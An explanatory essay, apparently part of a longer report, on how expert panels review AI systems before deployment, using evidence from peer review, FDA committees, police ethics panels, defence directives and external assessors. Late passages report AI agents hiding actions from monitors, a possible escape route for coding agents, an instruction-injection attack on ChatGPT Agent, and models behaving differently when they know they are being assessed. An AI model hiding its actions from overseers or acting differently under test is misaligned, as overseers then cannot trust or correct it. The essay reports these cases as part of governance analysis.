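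In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In the second experiment, the committees didn't know that the papers had duplicates.

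| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Split verdicts | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Split verdicts if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

The random figure for 2021 follows from the committees' average acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

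Many of the disagreements between the committees were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

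Reviewers seem better at recognising bad work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence found no link between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, but among the rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better.

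### What carries over to AI review

Conferences and funders can accept only a limited number of candidates, so they must choose among many decent ones. A panel reviewing one AI system decides whether it meets a standard, which is closer to spotting bad work. The panel can also order another test when members disagree about a fact. Both differences should make AI panels more consistent than the NeurIPS committees.

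At NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Across the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the reviewers weren't guessing. Even so, whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. Beygelzimer and colleagues blame uncertainty about which papers to flag. A hospital that relies on staff to notice when an AI tool needs a full review could have the same problem.

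A high approval rate, like that of UW Health's committee, can hide inconsistency. Two panels that each approved 90% of systems at random would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. To measure consistency, an organisation could send one system in ten to a second panel and compare the rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. When NeurIPS did this with papers, its reviewers' workload rose by about 10%.

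*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University panel that had to review AI research proposals before one programme could fund them. Across 41 proposals in its first year, the panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Of the researchers who answered a survey or gave an interview, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project. This is evidence that reviewers can influence developers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers changed one another's minds.

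Research funders have measured the effect of discussion more directly. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the funding decision for only 10% to 13% of proposals. If those proposals were close to the funding line, discussion may be working as intended, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

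Changing who sits on the panel is a common proposal for AI review, but research on grant panels shows that the effect is hard to judge. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement in evaluating clinical and translational science grant proposals* compared two panels that started with the same scores and comments on four proposals. One panel had only scientists, and the other also included community members. They reached different scoring decisions on all four proposals. The community members may have caused this, but the scores of Pier's panels also diverged, even though their membership did not differ in this way.

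### Writing before talking

The easiest remedy is for each member to write down a verdict and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's. The chair can then look for facts that appear on only one list. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of earlier research, people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. It also helps if members know each other's areas of expertise. If a written list raised the pharmacist's chance of reporting the dosing error from 40% to 90%, the panel would miss the error 10% of the time instead of 60%.

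NIH reviewers also write their assessments first, but Pier's panels still diverged from one another. One reason may be that people change their verdicts without changing their view of the facts. *NIH peer review* found that in real NIH panels, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also recorded changes to their scores on specific criteria. A chair could ask anyone who changes their verdict which fact persuaded them.

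The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with several rounds of anonymous answers. After each round, a coordinator sends members a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind them, and the members answer again. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual opinions in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Delphi showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

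In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), members make private estimates, discuss why they differ, and then make new private estimates, which a coordinator averages. Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and the second round improved the estimates further.

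Both methods suit questions with a numerical answer, such as how often users will get past a chatbot's safeguards. The panel must still decide how much risk to accept. Averaging can also obscure the view of a lone expert. If the pharmacist puts the chance of a serious dosing error at 90% and three colleagues put it at 2%, the average is 24%, so it is important that she explains her estimate before the second round.

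### Critics, imagined failures and quiet chairs

Some panels appoint a critic to argue against approval. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs similarly require a dissent report. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, according to the paper. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to disagree. An appointed critic of the medicines chatbot might argue skilfully against the 96% figure without learning about the children's doses.

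In a premortem, the members imagine that they approved the system and that it failed badly a year later, and each writes down why. This makes it easier for the pharmacist to mention the dosing error without seeming to oppose the project. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that the exercise lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study doesn't establish that people became better at telling bad plans from good ones.

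A chair can also hold back an opinion until everyone else has spoken. Leana (1985), in *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model*, found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation. This supports the practice only indirectly, because a directive leader does more than speak early. Waiting will also achieve little if everyone already knows the chair's opinion. Late remarks can still change reviewers' minds, and the one that moved three NIH reviewers from 4 to 5 came near the end of the discussion.

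Giving every member the complete file worked for the students choosing a president, who had 48 facts to read. It may work less well when the file runs to hundreds of pages. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload among the reported reasons that groups miss a hidden profile. Better forms may not help much, since Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and a more structured format to make grant reviewers only slightly more consistent.

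Choosing members who know each other has mixed effects. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked small groups to identify a criminal suspect. Strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included acquaintances did best when the crucial clues were split among the members. An AI panel of specialists is closer to the second case, which favours a standing committee over one that meets for the first time to judge a single system.

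## Voting rules, approval thresholds and conditional verdicts

A panel has to turn its members' opinions into one verdict, and the result can depend on the decision rule. If five of seven members want to approve a chatbot, it is approved under a majority rule but blocked under a unanimity rule. The boards in the RTI interviews used several rules, but there were too few boards to show which rule works best. Mathematics can help narrow the choice if its assumptions roughly fit the panel.

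### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting also comes from Condorcet's work of 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers majority votes between two options, such as guilty or innocent. It assumes that members are competent, meaning that each has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right. It also assumes that they are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

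For an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Suppose a panel has seven members who are each right 70% of the time. The chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, which add up to 87.4%. With 21 members the figure is 97.4%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time, so voting makes a poor panel worse.

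Independence is the harder assumption to meet. If all seven members rely entirely on one report that points to the right answer 70% of the time, they are all right or all wrong, and the panel does no better than one person. If they rely on the report in half of the cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right 78.7% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence tend to conflict. Members of a review panel become competent largely by reading the same file and talking to the same experts, which also gives them the same blind spots. A seven-member panel would therefore often gain more from a second, separate test of the system than from more members.

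### Catching a flaw that most members miss

Majority voting fails when most members are likely to overlook the problem. Suppose each of seven members has an independent 30% chance of seeing a system's fatal flaw, and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system. The panel can choose how many objections block a deployment.

| Objections needed to block | Unsafe system blocked | Safe system blocked |
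|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member has a veto) | 91.8% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 67.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 (a majority) | 12.6% | 0.02% |

If each of seven reviewers independently has a 70% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Letting any one reviewer veto deployment therefore blocks most unsafe systems, but also blocks nearly a third of safe ones. If a majority must object, the panel almost never blocks a safe system, but it lets through seven out of eight unsafe ones. Requiring two objections is a reasonable compromise that few panels seem to consider.

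These figures also assume that each member spots the flaw independently of the others. If the developer's file hides the flaw from everyone, the chance that at least one member sees it falls from 91.8% towards 30%.

A panel can limit the harm from mistaken vetoes by making vetoes temporary, so that any member can stop the vote until someone has checked a specific claim. The panel then catches as many flaws as it would with a permanent veto, but a mistaken objection delays a useful product by a day of testing instead of blocking it. The pharmacist who found the dosing error in the medicines chatbot, for example, can prove her point by asking the chatbot the same question again. Temporary vetoes work less well for objections that no test can settle, such as the view that a police force shouldn't predict crime at all.

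### Strategic voting under unanimity

The table assumes that members vote for what they privately believe, but a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to. When approval needs everyone's consent, a member's objection changes the outcome only if all the others want to approve. A doubtful member may therefore reason that her six colleagues saw something reassuring. If she initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each person's impression is right 70% of the time, six favourable impressions and her own unfavourable one give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, that it is safe, so she approves. Her colleagues may all be reasoning the same way, in which case their votes are poor evidence of what they saw.

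In the jury model in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), requiring a unanimous guilty verdict can lead to many wrongful convictions and acquittals, and adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more likely. For the seven-member panel, the model implies that members with doubts approve anyway about 70% of the time. The panel then approves 19% of unsafe systems and blocks 48% of safe ones, while a simple majority would misjudge 12.6% of each.

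The result depends on how sure members must be that a system is safe before they approve it. Those figures assume that they would approve any system more likely to be safe than not. A member who insisted on 99% certainty would still object, because odds of 69 to 1 amount to a probability of only 98.6%. On a panel of nine, eight favourable colleagues would bring her to 99.7%, so she would have a reason to drop her objection.

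Coughlan (2014), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors can talk before they vote and that real trials can end in a mistrial. When he added these features to the model, unanimity performed best. His version is closer to an AI review panel, whose members normally talk and can ask for another test when they can't agree. *Convicting the Innocent* is a better guide to panels that vote in writing without meeting.

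Some people vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three and six people a jury-like decision. Under a unanimity rule, a large share voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The strategic voting model explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' verdicts less well.

A unanimous verdict can also be a warning sign. By tradition, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that this rule makes sense when someone may have captured the court, because outsiders can't tell captured judges from honest judges who all agree. If seven independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, they will all vote to approve a safe system only 8% of the time. A panel that is always unanimous is therefore either reviewing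 easy cases or not judging independently.

### How much risk justifies a refusal

A voting rule doesn't tell members what they should vote for. Suppose a system brings a benefit *B* if it turns out to be safe and a loss *L* if it doesn't, and refusing it brings neither. If the probability of harm is *p*, approval is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. This is positive only when

p < B / (B + L).

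If a safe system would bring a benefit of 10 and an unsafe one a loss of 990, a member should approve deployment only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10/1,000, or 1%. A member who thinks the system is 97% likely to be safe should vote against it, because the remaining 3% risk is above that threshold. If the possible loss were 10, the same member should approve any system that is more likely to be safe than not.

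The choice of voting rule also depends partly on the stakes. If ten of 100 systems are unsafe and the error rates are those in the table above, a single veto lets through 0.8 unsafe systems on average and blocks 27 safe ones. At a loss of 990 units for each unsafe system approved and 10 for each safe one blocked, the total loss is about 1,090 units. Requiring two objections lets through 3.3 unsafe systems and raises the loss to about 3,300. If the loss from each unsafe system were only 20 units, the total would be about 290 under the veto and about 106 under the two-objection rule, so the veto would be too strict.

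In practice, nobody can measure *B* and *L* on one scale for a frontier model, and people disagree about them even when they agree on the probability of harm. In a speech in January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that for military AI, moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In terms of the formula, he was claiming that refusal itself does serious harm, which raises the threshold. If a panel writes down its estimates, others can at least see whether it disagrees with the developer about the evidence or about the stakes.

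The formula also leaves out the option to wait. If another month of testing could reveal the flaw, a panel may do better to wait even when approval looks slightly favourable. Some people would also demand a lower threshold for irreversible harm, because an average counts one disaster as equal to many small losses.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a hospital will accept a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations, and testers find none in 100 conversations. This is weak evidence that the chatbot meets the threshold, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would produce the same result 37% of the time.

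Two members can agree on all of this and reach opposite verdicts. One votes no because the hospital cannot rule out an unacceptable failure rate, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The other votes yes because nobody has shown such a rate, which puts the burden on the critics. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the usual 95% confidence takes 299 conversations without a failure, so a small test favours whichever side doesn't carry the burden.

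OpenAI took on the burden of proof when it treated Astra as Critical because it couldn't rule out that classification. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's contractor put the burden on the other side, and engineers felt they had to prove that launching was dangerous. Developers should usually carry the burden because they know the most about the system and can pay for more tests. But testing cannot rule out every harm, so a "cannot rule out" standard needs a numerical threshold. Without one, it would justify refusing every system.

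### How FDA committees vote

The largest body of evidence on votes by expert review panels comes from medicine, where FDA advisory committees vote on questions about new drugs and devices. Until 2007, members of the drug committees generally voted aloud, one after another. The FDA then moved to simultaneous voting, followed by an announcement of how each member voted.

The FDA kept the votes public because, according to its guidance, people should know which expert holds which opinion. The agency considers secret ballots generally inappropriate, but it notes a concern that voting in turn could compromise the result. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, list suspicion of collusion between experts and the drug industry among the reasons for open voting.

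The concern about voting in turn was justified, though the effect was modest. Newham and Midjord used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how many experts had followed earlier voters against their own judgement. About half were willing to do so, but only 9% of sequential votes, or about one on a committee of eleven, were cast this way, because many of the willing experts already agreed with the earlier voters. Temporary members followed others more than standing members did, and simultaneous voting made better use of what the experts knew. These figures come from a statistical model, since no one can observe opinions that members never voiced.

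Even when panel members vote simultaneously, they still speak in order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* analysed split votes on a panel for heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous votes. Early speakers may have won over enough colleagues to leave later dissenters outnumbered. Simple imitation seems unlikely to explain the pattern, because it would put late speakers in the majority. In practice, panels should vary who speaks first.

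In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) combined a model of FDA committees with transcripts of their meetings and found that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of decisions. This result is more encouraging than those from studies of grant panels, but it depends on their model of what a correct decision would have been.

The FDA's decisions usually match its advisory committees' votes. In one count of original drug applications, it approved 88% of those its committees endorsed and declined to approve 86% of those they didn't. In a wider set of meetings between 2008 and 2015, it departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. This agreement doesn't prove that the votes influence the agency, because its staff and the committee look at the same data and may reach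 the same conclusion.

### Aducanumab

The best-known departure from a committee's vote concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. A fuller analysis then found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

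In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial alone provided strong evidence that Biogen's drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether it was reasonable, given the other evidence, to treat that trial as the main evidence. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The committee applied the normal burden of proof, which required Biogen to show a benefit, and one successful trial out of two did not meet it.

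The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious illness onto the market based on its effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab cleared amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many scientists link to Alzheimer's disease. The FDA hadn't asked the committee to vote on this route. The closest question was whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying disease process. Five members had said yes, none had said no and six were uncertain. Three members resigned from the committee after the approval.

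The FDA's decision can be defended. Patients had a fatal disease and few treatments, so the possible benefit was large, and the committee's role was only advisory. But the committee voted on one question and the agency then decided another, so the near-unanimous vote had little bearing on the final decision. An AI company could similarly ask its panel about a full release and, if the panel votes no, launch a "limited preview" that the panel never considered. To prevent this, a panel can ask for a list of every form of release under consideration and vote on each.

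The approval required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit, with results due by 2030. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end that trial. The drug had been on sale for more than two years, and Biogen had not met the condition meant to settle whether it worked.

### Graded advice in the West Midlands

The FDA's committees mostly answer yes or no. The West Midlands Police ethics committee has more options, such as supporting a project, asking for more information or for minor or major changes, or advising against it. The committee advises on ethical questions raised by the work of the force's Data Analytics Lab (*Terms of Reference*, 2019).

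The committee can review a project more than once. In February 2023 it considered the final report on a vehicle-theft project and an "in principle" proposal about people who often call on the police, according to papers posted by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner. An early review is useful because the analysts can still change the design easily, but the committee has less information and may find it awkward to object later to something it approved in principle.

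In July 2020, the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) recorded "No advice required" for a project that the lab had dropped because it wasn't reliable enough, and praised the lab for dropping it. A simple count of verdicts would miss cases like this. The committee didn't refuse the project, but the prospect of a review may have encouraged the analysts to examine their own work more closely.

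The published papers also include the force's replies to objections. Earlier that year, one member of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) wanted outside legal advice on a data project about modern slavery. The force replied that its own joint legal service had written the advice, that there was no known precedent for going outside, and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add. Because the committee is only advisory, it can do little about such a reply beyond publishing it.

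The West Midlands Police ethics committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* lists predictive tools and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, among the subjects the panel reviewed that year. In December 2025, West Midlands Police disclosed that it was using four machine-learning models and referred the person who had asked to the panel's minutes for details of its projects.

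*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* evaluated the committee's influence through several methods, including 26 interviews. Marion Oswald, who presented the findings (Oswald, in *Bridging the gap*), also chairs the committee, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. Interviews can show whether officers remember the advice and thought it useful, but not what the force would have done without it. A stronger test would check every request for major changes since 2019 to see whether the force made them.

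### Joint sign-off for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Many of these weapons need a review before formal development and another before use in the field, and three senior officials must all approve each time. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research and engineering for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second.

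Each of the three officials therefore has a veto. At the error rates in the table above, three people would catch a fatal flaw 66% of the time and block a safe system 14% of the time. The officials' different expertise should make their mistakes overlap less than those of three engineers. But senior officials depend heavily on what their staff tell them.

The weapon must also pass tests before approval, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Some weapons, such as human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack, are exempt from the senior review.

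There is little evidence of how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to Breaking Defense, a news site. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need", so one official can set aside all three vetoes. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

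The directive's future is uncertain. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the procedure. The memorandum aims, among other things, to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, who wrote to the Pentagon to warn against shorter testing and weaker safeguards. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing such weapons into law, where they would be harder to waive or rewrite than in a directive.

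### Approval with conditions

Conditional approval can make sense for a system that is too risky for full release, because limiting its use also limits the possible loss. Suppose full release of a hospital tool has a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 990. The approval threshold, meaning the highest acceptable probability of harm, is then 10/1,000, or 1%. A trial on one ward, with extra staff watching, has a benefit of only 1 but a possible loss of only 20, so its threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A panel that puts the probability of harm at 3% should refuse full release and allow the trial, which will also provide better evidence for the next decision.

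The case for conditional approval fails if nobody enforces the limits. "The hospital will monitor performance" is a weak condition because it doesn't specify who will check what, or when the hospital must stop using the tool. A stronger condition would name the person responsible and end the approval automatically after six months unless the panel renews it. If the FDA had approved aducanumab for a fixed period, Biogen would have had to return with evidence to keep selling it.

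Monitoring is a common condition but easy to neglect. KJZZ reports that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon's guidelines call for this, but they are only a memo. The division that helps teach staff about them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

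A waiver removes a condition. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security recently authorized its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including a ban on a particular use. The officer must consult colleagues and record the reasons, and can't waive the law or governmentwide policy. Some flexibility is sensible because nobody writing a ban can foresee every case, but a ban that one official can lift is closer to a strong default.

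### Changes and appeals

An approval covers the system the panel examined, but AI systems change often. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon whose behaviour changes, for example by learning from new data, must be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm most panels, so they need a rule for which changes require a new review. For AI in medical devices, the FDA lets a manufacturer describe planned changes and the tests for them in its original application. Changes within the plan don't need a new application. This method works for changes the manufacturer can predict, such as retraining on more recent patients.

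ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment. The memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Where tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If the responsible official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

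Signed reasons and deadlines protect applicants from a reviewer who blocks a system by doing nothing. They also shift the burden of proof to reviewers who object, since they must explain their refusal in writing and expect a challenge. As reported, the memo has no matching procedure for challenging an approval. Reviewers who want to avoid trouble therefore have a reason to approve. That may suit a commander under drone attack, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a frontier model.

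One-sided appeals can have a large effect. Suppose a developer can take any refusal to a second panel of seven, with the same error rates and a single veto. The chance of blocking a safe system falls from 30.2% to 9.1%, since both panels would have to object. But the chance of approving an unsafe system rises from 8.2% to 15.8%, because it is approved if either panel misses the flaw. The second panel can avoid most of that increase by starting from the first panel's written objections, so that the developer has to answer them.

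## What outsiders can check and what is published

A developer that appeals against a refusal knows what the panel decided and usually why. Patients, customers and outside experts often know neither, so they have no basis for an appeal. A panel can decide separately whether to make public the evidence it saw, its discussion, its verdict and its reasons.

| Body | Evidence | Discussion | Verdict | Reasons |
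|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected test results | Closed | Public if the company releases the model | The company's own account, in the system card |
| Hospital board | Usually closed | Closed | Usually for staff only | Usually for staff only |
| West Midlands Police ethics committee | Project papers | Summary in public minutes | Public | In the minutes |
| FDA drug committee | Briefing papers, minus trade secrets | Public | Public, with each member's vote | Members explain their votes aloud |

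The two most open bodies in the table only advise. Bodies that make the final decision tend to publish less, even in the same field. FDA advisory committees have debated new drugs in public for decades, but the agency generally kept secret the letters telling companies why it wouldn't approve a drug until July 2025, when it published more than 200 of them.

Outsiders normally learn of a review decision at OpenAI only when the model is approved. The company confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after the press had reported it. If a company doesn't publish its refusals, outsiders can't calculate how often its reviewers refuse, or compare the models they reject with those they approve.

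### System cards as published reasons

The system card is the closest thing to a written judgment on a frontier model. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government. That October, OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 3, which it called the first major release of a new frontier model covered by the commitments.

Cards now report on behaviour as well as dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests of whether the model gets round restrictions, hides obstacles from users, takes destructive actions, obeys unauthorised requests from other AI agents, or breaks OpenAI's rules of conduct.

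OpenAI writes in the same post that its release decisions draw on much broader evidence than these scores, including what staff see during training and internal use. A reader of the card therefore can't reconstruct the decision from the scores. The scores may also misstate how a model behaves in practice. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remain useful for comparing models.

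The developer also chooses which outside findings to include. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which companies describe their safety practices, OpenAI writes that it reports such findings "where possible and relevant". Readers can sometimes check the choice against the assessor's own publications, but only if the assessor's contract lets it publish. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, summarizes its tests of pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

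### Government testers

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before release, concentrating on abilities that threaten national security. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies, that it had given both bodies early versions of its o3 model. CAISI tested cyber and biological abilities, and UK AISI tested cyber and chemical abilities, among others.

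Outside testers, like OpenAI's own, can get models with fewer safeguards. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI writes that it has also given them early versions of models and some of its own test results. Several testers could read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

CAISI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that makes an AI agent follow someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in.

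CAISI had early access to the product but carried out this attack on the released version. Early access let the team learn how the system was built, which presumably helped later, but the team didn't find the flaws before release. A panel that reads "government experts tested this model" in a file should ask which version they tested, for how long, and whether they finished.

OpenAI describes its agreements with both bodies as voluntary. Neither body can stop a release under these agreements, so a bad result matters only if the company's own reviewers act on it or publicity forces the company to respond.

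OpenAI's 2023 update also mentioned a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of ability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was hardly independent, and it later confirmed to the New York Times that it had tested an early GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. An approval requirement does little to control deployment if a company can give users access to a system before the board knows about it.

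### Private assessors and what they may disclose

Private assessors usually work under contracts that the developer helped write. METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and METR examined whether the method was sound. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal review panel, the Safety Advisory Group, before the release, but METR had no vote on the panel's decision. At the start of its public account, METR discloses that a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text.

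In a deeper exercise between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the software that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible route for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they didn't verify the fixes.

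OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors had agreed not to disclose independently what it removed.

To see why this last condition matters, suppose assessors carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 20. The developer removes the problem from half of those 20 reports before publication, without leaving a trace. Readers then see 90 clean reports, 10 of which omit a serious problem, so a clean report has about an 11% chance of omitting one.

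Now suppose the assessors can state when a redaction has affected their conclusions. The developer still hides 10 problems, and it redacts eight of the 80 harmless reports for innocent reasons. Readers see 72 unmarked reports that they can trust and 18 marked ones, 10 of which hide a problem. They don't learn what the problems are, but they know which reports to ask about.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

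On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published later that month, welcomed these promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in their decisions.

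OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that examines how models behave, and Goodfire is a company whose tools show what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Subject | Payment from OpenAI | Publication |
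|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Yes | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Some findings; most are for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No | One report, on released models only, with redactions |

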